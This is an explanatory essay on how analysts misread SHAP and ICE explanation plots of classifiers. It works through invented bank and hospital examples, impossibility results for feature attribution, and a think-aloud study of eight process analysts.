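# How decision-makers misread explanation plots, and how right decisions can rest on wrong readings

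## What explanation plots show

An explanation plot is a chart meant to show why a classifier made a prediction, or how the classifier behaves in general. A classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as whether a patient will recover quickly or slowly, or whether a borrower will repay or default. Developers build one by running a learning algorithm on past cases with known outcomes. The resulting program is often too large for anyone to trace by hand from input to output, so the plots are intended to give people something they can follow.

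In this invented example, an attorney asks a bank to close the account of a client who has died. The bank creates the request (event 1), evaluates it (event 2), works out the outstanding balance (event 3) and looks for the heirs (event 4). After a final evaluation, it either executes the request or sends it to credit collection, which is slow and expensive. A risk assessment, which checks the account's history for suspicious activity, is optional, and nobody has run one for this request. The numbers below are also invented, but the outline of the process comes from *Explainable predictive process monitoring* (Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues, 2024), a study of how process analysts use explanation plots.

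### From an unfinished case to a score

The bank wants its warning before the request goes wrong, so the classifier has to work on a case that is still running. It uses the part of the case available at that moment, called the prefix. In *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring*, Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues (2017) define the prefix of length *l* as the first *l* events of a case, so a complete case [e₁, …, eₙ] has the prefix [e₁, …, eₗ]. When the bank has worked out the balance but has not yet looked for heirs, the request has a prefix of length three. To train the classifier, developers cut completed requests into prefixes and label each prefix with the final outcome of the whole request.

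A classifier takes a list of fixed length as its input, so each prefix must be converted into such a list. The entries are called features. Real systems have dozens, but this example uses two. Feature A is the outstanding balance (€8,000 for this request), and feature B is whether a risk assessment has taken place (none has). Feature A is blank before event 3, and feature B is blank before event 2.

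The model outputs a prediction, here a score between 0 and 100 that estimates the percentage chance of credit collection. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no. With the threshold at 50, scores of 51 and 90 both count as "collection". *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) also separates these two steps. This separation matters because the attributions in the plots divide up the score and do not include the threshold.

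### Dividing a prediction among its features

A feature attribution is a number that measures how far one feature moved a prediction from a baseline. The baseline is usually the average prediction over past cases, which is the best guess about a new case when none of its features are known.

Suppose that the average prediction is 40 with neither feature known, 50 with only the balance known, 60 with only the missing risk assessment known, and 90 with both. The prediction for this request is then 50 points above the baseline. How many of those points are attributed to the balance depends on the order in which the features are added. The balance adds 10 points if it comes first (from 40 to 50) and 30 if it comes second (from 60 to 90). The two features interact, and neither order is more correct than the other.

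A feature's SHAP value is its average contribution over the two orders. The balance gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20. The missing risk assessment adds 20 when it comes first (40 to 60) and 40 when it comes second (50 to 90), so it gets 30. The two values sum to 50, the full difference between 40 and 90.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the method its name and its general form. Write F for the set of all features, S for a subset that leaves out feature *i*, and v(S) for the average prediction when only the features in S are known. Then

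$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is what feature *i* adds when the features in S are already there. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. With two features, both fractions equal one half, and the formula reduces to the sum above.

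SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on Shapley values, which divide a payout among players in cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee justify this use of Shapley values by showing that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only SHAP has three properties. First, the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction. Second, an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are doing, its attribution does not fall.

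The numbers on a plot are nearly always estimates. With 20 features there are over a million subsets, so for many kinds of model the software uses only a sample of them. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from past cases and averages the results, often assuming that the features are independent.

An attribution of this kind is a local explanation, which concerns one prediction for one case. A global explanation concerns the classifier's behaviour over many cases. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods* that SHAP values can serve for both, since one can compute them for every case in a dataset and summarise the results. The first thing to settle about a chart is which kind of explanation it shows.

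### Four plots of one request

The single-prediction plot shows the hand calculation as bars for one case at one prefix length. Each row shows a feature and its value, such as "risk assessment = none", and the horizontal axis gives the SHAP value in the units of the score. A bar to the right of zero means that the feature raised the score, and a bar to the left means that the feature lowered it. At prefix length four, the bank request has two bars, both to the right, one 20 points long and the other 30. A correct reading of the plot is: "The missing risk assessment accounts for 30 of the 50 points by which this request's score exceeds the average, and the balance accounts for the other 20."

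Versions of this plot differ in ways that matter to a newcomer. In SHAP's *waterfall plot*, which the standard software package draws, each bar starts where the last one ended, so a reader can follow the bars from the baseline to the prediction. SHAP also sorts the rows by the size of the attribution. The bar plot that Rizzi and colleagues gave their analysts doesn't sort its rows, and their order has no meaning.

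Units vary too. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular type of model, the SHAP software works by default in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance for an outcome divided by the chance against it. A bar of length 1 then represents a larger change in percentage points when the predicted probability is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. Whatever the scale, the bar is measured in units of the model's output and, as Salih and colleagues warn, not in the feature's own unit. The 20 attached to the balance therefore means 20 points of score, not 20 euros.

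Features can also be less familiar than a balance. In the plots that Rizzi and colleagues used to introduce the task, each feature was a position in the sequence, and its value was the activity at that position. The longest bar was for "High Insurance Check" at position four, with a SHAP value of 0.8. They labelled the axis as a correlation with the prediction, although it shows SHAP values.

An over-time plot repeats the exercise at every prefix length. The horizontal axis gives the prefix length, the vertical axis the SHAP value, and each feature has its own line. One mark on a line is the attribution of one feature in the prediction made at that length. For the bank request, with the baseline held at 40 throughout to keep the sums short, the figures behind the plot might be these:

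| Prefix length | Latest event | Balance | Risk assessment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request created | 0 (blank) | 0 (blank) | 40 |
| 2 | Request evaluated | 0 (blank) | +15 | 55 |
| 3 | Balance worked out | +25 | +20 | 85 |
| 4 | Heirs investigated | +20 | +30 | 90 |

The last row repeats the single-prediction plot. A correct reading of the rows together would be that, between the predictions at lengths three and four, the attribution of the balance fell from 25 to 20 and that of the missing risk assessment rose from 20 to 30.

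The balance's attribution could fall five points while the balance stayed at €8,000 because each row is a new prediction, made here by a separate classifier. Developers often group prefixes before training, and *Exploring Interpretability for Predictive Process Analytics* (2019) lists length as one basis for grouping them. Even with a single classifier, an attribution can change when other features do.

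The plot has values only at whole prefix lengths, so a smooth curve between lengths three and four represents no data. A line can run along zero either because the feature has no value yet, as with the balance at lengths one and two, or because it has a value that makes no difference to the prediction. In the version that Rizzi and colleagues used, readers had to hover over the line to see which was the case.

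Unlike the bars, such a plot also shows whether an event's attribution is stable as the case grows. In that study's introductory example, the event at position two switched between raising and lowering the prediction, while the attribution of the event at position four stayed positive from length four onwards.

The dataset plot leaves the individual request behind. It takes one feature and sets out its possible values along the horizontal axis. For each value it gives two things on two vertical axes: the average outcome, between 0 and 1, and the number of past cases. Suppose the bank's records hold 1,000 requests without a risk assessment, of which 600 went to collection, and 1,000 with one, of which 200 did. Coding collection as 1, the plot has a mark at 0.6 over "none" and a mark at 0.2 over "done", each with a count of 1,000. The correct sentence is about the past: "Of the 1,000 earlier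 requests without a risk assessment, 60 per cent went to collection." (Rizzi and colleagues code the outcomes the other way round, with 1 for a request that the bank executes.)

This 60 per cent is a different quantity from the 60 in the hand calculation, which was an average *prediction*. The two will be close if the classifier fits the records well, but one can draw the dataset plot without a classifier, which makes it a rather marginal member of the family. Rizzi and colleagues describe it both as based on ICE plots and as mainly a collection of statistics on the training data. The second description is safer for anyone who has to read the plot.

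An actual ICE (individual conditional expectation) curve, as described in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013), plots the predictions for one case as one feature runs through its range and all the others stay fixed. For the bank request at prefix length four, the horizontal axis could be the balance from €0 to €10,000 and the vertical axis the score. Each point on the curve is the score of an altered copy of the request. The curve passes through 90 at €8,000, the real balance, and through, say, 55 at €2,000. The second point means "With a balance of €2,000 and the rest of its input unchanged, this request would get a score of 55 from this classifier." If the two features are independent, averaging the curve over the balances of all past requests gives the 60 that stood for "only the missing risk assessment known".

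Goldstein and colleagues introduced ICE plots, which draw one curve for every case in the data, because an older chart, the partial dependence plot, shows only the average of those curves. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose steeply with one feature in about half the cases and fell just as steeply in the rest, depending on the sign of another feature. The average was nearly flat, as if the first feature hardly mattered, while the separate curves showed both slopes. With many cases, however, the curves overlap so much that nobody can pick out a single one, which is why *VINE* (2019) calls ICE plots local in name but doubts that they are local in practice.

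### Who reads the plots, and what for

In business operations, the readers are process analysts and managers. *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* (2022) describes explanations based on Shapley values inside IBM's Process Mining suite, a commercial product for business users. Someone handling a running request decides whether to step in, for instance by ordering the risk assessment now, while someone responsible for the process decides whether to make the assessment compulsory for every request. The dataset plot is the natural choice for the second decision.

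Günther and colleagues also imagine a doctor who receives a prediction about chronic heart disease for a 43-year-old, with a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and must decide whether to trust it. Their loan applicant instead wants to know whether earning more would be enough to get the loan. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the professionals who use them to interpret the output. Günther and colleagues write that this requirement starts in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

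### Reading, decision and reason

When an analyst looks at the bars for the bank request and then tells a colleague what to do, the analyst's reading of the plot, decision and stated reason are three separate things. The reading is what the analyst takes the plot to mean, for instance that the missing risk assessment pushed the score up more than the balance did. The decision might be to order the assessment. The stated reason for that decision may or may not mention the plot.

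One can check an analyst's reading by comparing it with the plot, and the decision by comparing it with whatever the people who set the task consider the right course. Checking the reason for the decision takes more work, because the analyst has to state it, and then someone has to ask whether it follows from the reading and whether it would support the decision if it were true.

When Rizzi and colleagues analyzed their recordings, they used separate codes for correct and wrong interpretations, correct and wrong decisions, and the reasoning behind a decision. Their task sheets, printed in the 2022 preprint *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* by Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues, make much the same distinction. For a bank request headed to credit collection, the expected reading is that it will go there because nobody ran a risk assessment, and the expected decision is to run one. The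 expected reason is that the missing assessment is highly correlated with the bad outcome.

An analyst can match that sheet on the reading but not on the decision, or the reverse. Someone who misreads the risk assessment's bar as showing that the lack of an assessment *lowered* the score may still order one, because the bank's manual recommends it. Someone else may read both bars correctly and decline, because an assessment costs more than the bank would save.

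## Deciding what counts as a correct reading

Researchers have to decide what a plot supports before they can mark an analyst's reading of it as wrong. An answer key lists those conclusions, along with some tempting ones that the plot doesn't support. It is best to write the key before the first session, because many misreadings are plausible, and a researcher who has just heard a sensible person explain that a negative bar means "we need more of this" may be inclined to accept it.

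The key should include some out-of-scope questions, to which the correct reply is "cannot tell from this". In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) wrote two statements for each explanation they tested, and participants could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One explanation was a bar chart of how important seven biomarkers were to a model that predicted disease risk. The chart was enough to check the first statement, that the model used all seven and that glucose was the most important. The second statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the bars showed how much each feature influenced the prediction, but not in which direction. Using both kinds of statement also helps identify participants who answer "cannot infer" every time.

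The researchers explained only small, transparent models so they could check each statement against the model. They also piloted the study with 12 researchers and 15 online participants.

The answer has to come from the plot alone. A doctor may know from medical training that high insulin is a bad sign and answer "true" to the second statement, perhaps correctly, but that answer did not come from the plot.

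### Which questions each plot can answer

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, used four questions that suit most explanation plots. They showed people the case of a credit card customer whose application for a higher limit had scored 31. They asked which three features had the biggest impact on the score, whether a given feature's current value had contributed positively or negatively, whether the score would go up or down if that value increased while the others stayed the same, and what the customer could change to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations in the study supports an answer to all four questions.

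Their key covers SHAP bars and ICE curves. The table extends it to the over-time plot and the dataset plot, and adds the question of whether a pattern holds for other cases.

| Question | Single-prediction plot | Over-time plot | Dataset plot | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which feature mattered most to this score? | Yes: the one with the longest bar | Yes, at each prefix length: the line farthest from zero | No: it covers one feature and no score | No: it gives the score at other values, not the feature's share of this score |
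| Did the feature raise or lower the score? | Yes, compared with the baseline | Yes, at each prefix length | No: it gives past outcomes only | No: it has no baseline |
| What if its value rose? | No: the bar compares the present value with the average | No: the line moves because the case grows | No: past cases with a higher value may differ in other ways | Yes, for this model, with the other features fixed |
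| What should be changed? | No | No | No | In part: it shows which values of this one feature would give the desired score |
| Does this hold for other cases? | No: one case | No: one case | Yes, for past cases as a group | No: another case may have a different curve |

People are likely to dispute some of these entries. A feature can have a steep ICE curve and a SHAP value near zero if its value in the case gives about the average score. The steep curve looks like evidence that the feature mattered, but it covers every value the feature could take, and the case has only one of them.

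In the bank example, the line for the balance on the over-time plot fell while the balance itself stayed the same, so readers can mistake a falling line for the effect of a falling value.

The "in part" for ICE curves is stricter than the key in *Explanation Navigator*, which allows adding up the effects of changes to several features. That works only if the features don't interact. Suppose lowering the balance to €2,000 would cut the bank request's score from 90 to 55, and running the risk assessment instead would cut it to 60. Adding the two reductions gives a score of 25. But if the classifier penalises only the combination of a large balance and a missing assessment, either change alone removes most of the penalty, and making both might lower the score only to 50. The two separate curves would look the same whether or not the features interact.

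### A negative bar does not mean that more would help

The "no" that most needs a proof is the one for "what if its value rose?" under the single-prediction plot. Take a bank that scores loan applicants, where a higher score is better. Its model is additive, which means that each feature adds its own number of points whatever the other features are. The number of open accounts adds these points:

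| Open accounts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | −10 | +10 | +20 | −5 | −15 |

The five possible numbers of accounts are equally common, so the average contribution is (−10 + 10 + 20 − 5 − 15) / 5 = 0. If the features are also independent, learning that an applicant has three accounts lowers the expected score by 5 whatever order the features are added in, so the SHAP value is −5. Günther and colleagues point out that in an additive model, the SHAP value is always the feature's own contribution minus that contribution's average.

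An applicant with no accounts therefore gets an attribution of −10, and an applicant with three gets −5, so both plots have a bar to the left of zero. For the first applicant, one more account changes the contribution from −10 to +10 and raises the score by 20. For the second, it changes the contribution from −5 to −15 and lowers the score by 10. Positive bars don't show whether another account would raise or lower the score either. Going from one account to two raises it by 10, and going from two to three lowers it by 25.

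Knowing the exact length of the bar does not solve the problem either. A second model could give −10, −20, +5, +10 and +15 points for zero, one, two, three and four accounts. These also average zero, so an applicant with no accounts gets −10 under both models. One more account would add 20 points under the first model and subtract 10 under the second, but the applicant's two plots could be identical.

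The bar compares the present value with the average, while the question is about the next value. To answer it from the bar, the reader has to know the shape of the function. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the function is linear, the attribution equals the slope times the difference between the present value and the average value. Someone who knows that the model is linear and that applicants have two accounts on average could work out from a bar of −10 at zero accounts that each account adds 5 points. A single-prediction plot doesn't normally include that information.

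Kumar and colleagues also give an example where the score is a curved function of *x*, 2 − (*x* − 1)². *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average score is 0. A person with *x* = 1 scores 2 and gets an attribution of +2. A score of 2 is the maximum, so any change in *x* would lower it, but this person might reasonably take the positive attribution to mean that a higher *x* would be even better.

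### The general impossibility result

In the accounts example, the bar for the applicant with no accounts can be any length while the effect of opening the first account stays the same. If zero accounts adds 50 points, one account adds 70, and two, three and four accounts each subtract 40, that applicant's bar is +50. The average is still zero, and opening the first account still gains 20 points. The bar disappears if zero accounts adds nothing, one account adds 20, and the contributions of the other three values total −20.

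*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is *complete* if its baseline and attributions add up to the prediction. It is *linear*, in the paper's sense, if each feature in an additive model gets the attribution it would get if its part were the whole model.

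Suppose a user wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the score behaves when one feature moves a short distance from its present value, for instance that it rises or that it falls. The user may apply any rule that turns the attributions into a choice, including a rule with an element of chance. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Each figure is for the model on which the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

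$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values beyond the short distance in question, and some of the baseline cases must have such values. Second, the range of possible models must include functions that behave as either hypothesis requires near the case and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. As in the accounts example, the proof constructs a model for any combination of local behaviour and attribution. The proof covers continuous features, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few values.

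A positive attribution therefore does not, in general, mean that raising the feature raises the score, and a zero attribution does not mean that the score would stay the same if the feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

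The problem also occurs outside the worst case, in simple curves and in trained models. For curves of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random, between 25 and 50 per cent of the time the sign of the attribution at *x* = 1 does not match the direction of the curve, under a mild condition on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably.

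The theorem does not limit someone who can rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for sensitivity, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent, provided the output cannot change faster than the inputs. An ICE curve also reruns the model, but for one feature, which is why it gets a "yes" where the SHAP bar gets a "no".

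*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer by testing whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. The test starts with all the models that give the same prediction for a case and keeps only those that also give the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining set is less complex, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. SHAP values fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the model is a sum of trees that each use one feature. They pass for trees with a fixed maximum depth if the test uses enough data points.

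So if a provider discloses that a model is simple, readers can learn something from its SHAP values, though it may not be enough for their purpose. Even though a tree of depth three can represent the points for open accounts, readers can't tell from the sign of the bar whether another account would help.

### What readers assume about SHAP values

A reader with SHAP values for many cases is in a better position. In their 2026 paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues return to the doctor whose 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and examine what the doctor might conclude.

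The doctor may first assume stability, meaning that similar patients have similar SHAP values. The doctor can check this with a SHAP dependence plot, which shows each patient as a dot, with age on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value for age on the vertical. In the paper's example, most patients of about 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1, so the assumption seems to hold. In a counterexample, the patient's 50 nearest neighbours include people of almost the same age whose values have opposite signs. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so they cannot all be stable in a region where the prediction varies sharply between similar patients.

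Suppose the dots are stable and rise with age, reaching zero at 53. The doctor may then extrapolate that this patient would have a higher predicted risk at 53, or assume that predicted risk rises with age in general (monotonicity). Günther and colleagues show a case in which the dots rise with age but the patient's predicted risk falls when only age increases.

This is possible because the plot contains only the SHAP values for age, and a change in age can alter the SHAP values of other features too. If ten more years raised the value for age by 0.1 and lowered the value for chest pain during exercise by 0.3, the predicted risk would fall by 0.2. (These two figures are invented. In the paper's example, the value for chest pain varied from 0.3 to 0.5 among patients who all had it, so something other than the symptom itself was affecting it.)

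An additive model doesn't have this problem, and the dots show exactly how the prediction changes with age. A dependence plot of the open-accounts model would reproduce the row of points. One bar from that model isn't enough to work out how the prediction would change if the feature's value rose, but a reader who knows that the model is additive can work it out from the full set of bars.

An explanation card would show the doctor how close the model comes to this ideal. Its provider first defines a region around the patient, using the range of values among the 50 nearest neighbours. For each feature, the card has a dependence plot of the patients in that region, with a curve fitted to their SHAP values. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes in prediction that the provider found by varying the feature for each of those patients. The doctor can use the curve to estimate how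 the prediction would change with the feature if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart, because the plot then doesn't reflect that change.

The paper supports this with a bound. If the variance that remains in each SHAP value once its own feature is held fixed averages at most ε in the region, then some additive model matches the real one there with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε, where *d* is the number of features. The condition is demanding, since with ten features ε must be at most 0.0001 to guarantee a root mean squared error of no more than 0.1.

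An answer key therefore applies to a plot together with its accompanying text. For the same SHAP value, a bare bar plot can leave the question "what if it rose?" open, while a card can support an approximate answer. Whether readers take in what the card adds needs testing.

### What "mattered most" can mean

According to the table, a single-prediction plot shows which feature mattered most. That reading is safe only if "mattered most" means "has the longest bar", because the order of the bars can depend on choices that have little to do with the case.

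Kumar and colleagues show that attributions can change when the data contain the same information twice. In the bank example, the balance had an attribution of 20 and the missing risk assessment had 30. Suppose the bank adds a field called "risk report on file", which is blank exactly when nobody has run an assessment. The average score for each combination of known features stays the same, but there are now three features and six orders in which to add them. The balance adds 10 points in the third of orders where it comes first and 30 in the rest, so its attribution rises to 23.3. The missing assessment and the missing report get 13.3 each. The balance now has the longest bar, although every real request gets the same score as before.

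Features that merely overlap cause a related problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, considers two correlated features that play the same role in producing the outcome. For any model that ranks the first above the second, an equally accurate model ranks them the other way. In the preprint's simulations, the order flipped about half the time. A reader who correctly names the longest bar has therefore learned about one model, and retraining might change which bar is longest.

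Multiplying features can also hide differences between them. Kumar and colleagues show that when the score is the product of independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the score, whatever its value. With values of 10 and 0.1, the score is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet adding 1 to the smaller value raises the score by 10, while adding 1 to the larger raises it by only 0.1.

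Another criticism starts from a logical definition of importance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, but only when none of them is left out. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of exactly zero while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. These are exact values, so better estimation would not help. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a regression model where the same problem occurs.

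Defenders of SHAP can reply that attribution and relevance are different measures, so a mismatch between them is not an error. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that supporters of Shapley values have promised more, for instance that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The objection seems fair as far as the arithmetic goes, but most people would take "important" to mean that the prediction depends on the feature, and the critics are right about that. The writer of an answer key can avoid the dispute by asking which feature has the largest attribution and treating "the prediction would have been different without it" as a separate, out-of-scope claim.

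### Claims about the model, the data and the world

A sentence about open accounts can be a claim about any of these:

- **The model:** "With one more account and nothing else changed, this classifier would give the applicant 20 more points." Anyone with access to the classifier can check this by running it again.
- **The data:** "Past applicants with one account repaid more often than those with none." Checking this takes only the records.
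- **The world:** "If this applicant opens an account, she will be more likely to repay." This requires an experiment, or good reasons to believe that accounts affect repayment.

ICE curves support claims about the model, and dataset plots support claims about the data. SHAP values are harder to classify because there are two ways to average over the unknown features. The conditional version averages over cases that resemble the present one in the known features. Kumar and colleagues explain that this version can give an attribution to a feature the classifier ignores, if that feature helps to predict one the classifier uses. Its values therefore reflect both the model and the data.

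The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, and always gives zero to a feature the model ignores. Its attributions therefore reflect the model more closely, but the model has to score cases that could never occur. For example, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, the software will still use combinations in which it isn't. The model was not trained on such cases, but its scores for them still affect the attributions.

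The name "interventional" can also mislead readers. The intervention overwrites an input to the classifier and changes nothing about the applicant. Günther and colleagues say that people commonly misinterpret interventional SHAP values as evidence of statistical or causal relationships in the real world.

An attribution doesn't show that an intervention would work, for two reasons. It doesn't show how the score would respond to a change, as we saw in the open-accounts example. And a change that moves the score might not change the outcome.

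The bank's past closure requests illustrate the second gap. Suppose requests go to collection 80 per cent of the time when the heirs dispute the estate and never when they don't, whether or not staff run an assessment. Staff tend to skip the assessment when there is a dispute, so 750 of the 1,000 requests without an assessment were disputed, compared with 250 of the 1,000 with one. That accounts for all 600 collections in the first group and all 200 in the second. A classifier with no information about disputes would learn to give assessed requests a lower score. The claim about the data would be true, and so would the claim that running an assessment lowers the score, but ordering an assessment would not prevent any collections.

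Real changes also take time and affect other features. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old loan applicant who learns that she would get the loan if she had $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she applies again, but the advice applied to a 32-year-old with everything else the same.

"Run the assessment and this request will avoid collection" should therefore count as an unsupported conclusion for all four plots, whatever the bank's manual recommends. Rizzi and colleagues expected their process analysts to infer this kind of intervention from a correlation, so their answer key is open to dispute.

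## Relying on the latest input or on one plot

Rizzi and colleagues wrote that answer key for a study in which they recorded eight process analysts thinking aloud while working through the plots. All eight had a background in business process management, and four also had expertise in predicting how running cases will end. The 2022 preprint calls those four experts in machine learning, while the 2024 journal version calls them experts in predictive process monitoring. The journal version also adds a table of the analysts' years of experience and softens two verdicts on the analysts, both discussed below.

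### Eight analysts and seven tasks

The financial scenario involved the bank that closes accounts. In the medical scenario, a hospital treats patients with fractures. Staff examine the patient, and if they want an X-ray, they first assess its risk. They may then reposition the bone, apply a cast or operate. Patients must have rehabilitation after surgery, but otherwise the doctor decides whether to prescribe it. The classifier predicts whether the patient will recover quickly.

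Rizzi and colleagues modelled both scenarios on realistic processes but did not run the study in a workplace. Few organisations use such predictions yet, and analysts in their own workplaces would have relied on what they already knew.

After a warm-up with an insurance claim, the analysts used the single-prediction plot, the over-time plot and the dataset plot in each scenario. In the preprint, Rizzi and colleagues list the answers they expected:

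| Case | Plot | Expected reading | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with a slow predicted recovery | Single-prediction | Slow because she has no rehabilitation | Recommend rehabilitation |
| Patient with a quick predicted recovery | Single-prediction | Quick because of her age | Do not recommend it |
| Patient with a quick predicted recovery | Over-time | The main reason is age after two events, the rehabilitation prescription after three, age after four, and the prescription after five | Do not recommend it, because its importance is unstable |
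| All patients | Dataset | Recovery is fast with rehabilitation and slow without | Recommend it for everyone |
| Request heading for collection | Single-prediction | Collection because there was no risk assessment | Run one |
| Request heading for collection | Over-time | At first the type of requester and account, then, from three events on, the missing assessment | Run one |
| All requests | Dataset | The bank tends to execute requests that had an assessment | Make it compulsory |

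Each analyst has a code. The first letter is B if the analyst has expertise only in process management, or P if they also have expertise in prediction. The second letter is M if they started with the medical scenario, or F if they started with the financial one.

### Row order, flat lines and unbalanced records

Three analysts wrongly thought that the order of the rows in the single-prediction plot meant something. BM2 and BF2 took the higher features to be more important, and PM2 took them to come earlier in the case. Both mistakes are understandable. The standard SHAP software does sort its rows by importance, so BM2 and BF2 would have been right about one of its charts. Rizzi and colleagues suspect that the warm-up plot encouraged PM2's mistake, because all its features had names like "event 1" and "event 4".

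Some analysts had trouble with the word "stable" when reading the over-time plot. In the warm-up, the facilitator asked which features were most stable in their importance for the prediction. These analysts looked for a flat line, but a line that stays at zero is also flat. They saw the problem immediately, and BF1 said of one such feature, "It is stable but it's useless". Five of the eight analysts, including BF1, then chose lines that stayed flat after taking a positive value, which was the answer Rizzi and colleagues wanted.

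It seems harsh to call the first answer a misreading. A line at zero *is* stable in the ordinary sense, and the real error would be to conclude that the feature matters. BM1's answer was further off. BM1 chose only the feature with the highest value at the last prefix, which is an answer about size rather than stability. (The two versions of the study quote BM2 differently on this question, so the pattern across analysts is safer evidence than any one quotation.)

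Two analysts at first struggled with the dataset plot's two vertical axes and the term "average label value", which means the average outcome. BF1 and PF1 worried that the model might be unreliable or biased if one outcome was much more common than the other in the records. In the preprint, Rizzi and colleagues reply that no technical argument supports this worry and that BF1 and PF1 were reading too much into the plot. The journal version drops the first point and offers the second only as one possible interpretation.

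BF1 and PF1 were right to retreat. In one set of hospital billing records that other researchers have used to test such classifiers, only about 5 per cent of cases have the positive outcome. A classifier that never predicted that outcome would be right 95 per cent of the time but would find none of the cases that matter. BF1 and PF1 couldn't tell from the plot whether anything like this had happened to the model. In the bank example, readers can work out from the dataset plot that 800 of 2,000 past requests went to collection, but the plot doesn't show the classifier's mistakes. A fair marker would accept their concern about the data and treat any verdict on the model as beyond what the plot can support.

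### Four analysts who used only the last prefix

In the medical task with the over-time plot, BM1, BM2, PM2 and PF1 used only the attributions at the last prefix. All four still made the expected decision, which Rizzi and colleagues put down to coincidence. The researchers suggest that the four were following a principle BM1 had stated, that a later prediction is more accurate "because then you have more information".

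These analysts had in effect turned the over-time plot back into a single-prediction plot and ignored what it adds.

It is unclear how the last prefix could have led them to the expected decision. After five events, the rehabilitation prescription was the main reason for predicting a quick recovery. If the doctor had prescribed rehabilitation, someone who looked only at that point might well recommend going ahead with it, but the expected answer was no. If the doctor had decided against it, the patient would seem to be doing well without it, and "no" would follow naturally. The answer sheet names the feature but not its value, and Rizzi and colleagues don't report what the four said about it.

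An analyst could also answer "no" without relying on the attributions, seeing no reason to intervene because the prediction was already good. BF2 argued this way about the patient in the single-prediction task whose age explained her good prediction.

In the financial task with the over-time plot, the missing risk assessment is the main reason from the third event onwards, so the last point and the whole line both support running the assessment. Someone who used only the last prefix would give the expected answer, and nobody could tell from the decision alone that they had ignored the earlier ones.

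Rizzi and colleagues give a second example of a correct decision based on wrong reasoning. In the first medical task, some analysts recommended rehabilitation because it seemed to be the only option. BM2 explained that "it's the only thing that the [doctor] can change, or affect". The interview may have encouraged this, since one of the set questions asked about rehabilitation by name. BM1 had to be reminded that doing nothing was also an option.

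BM2's reason isn't a misreading of the plot. A doctor can't change a patient's age, so it makes sense to look first at what they can change. But this only narrows down what to act on, and doesn't show that acting would help. The same reason would have supported rehabilitation just as well if the bar had pointed the other way.

### When the last prefix is enough

The four analysts had a better case than the word "coincidence" suggests, because the last prefix is the only right place to look for why the classifier makes its current prediction. In the bank example, the attributions of 20 and 30 at length four account for the present score of 90. Those at length three account for a score of 85, which the bank no longer uses.

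BM1's principle about accuracy also holds up fairly well. In *Temporal Stability in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues (2017) compared seven prediction methods on twelve tasks, using records that included loan applications, sepsis patients and traffic fines. For each prefix length, they measured accuracy as the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. On several tasks, accuracy fell as the prefixes got longer, which seems to contradict the principle.

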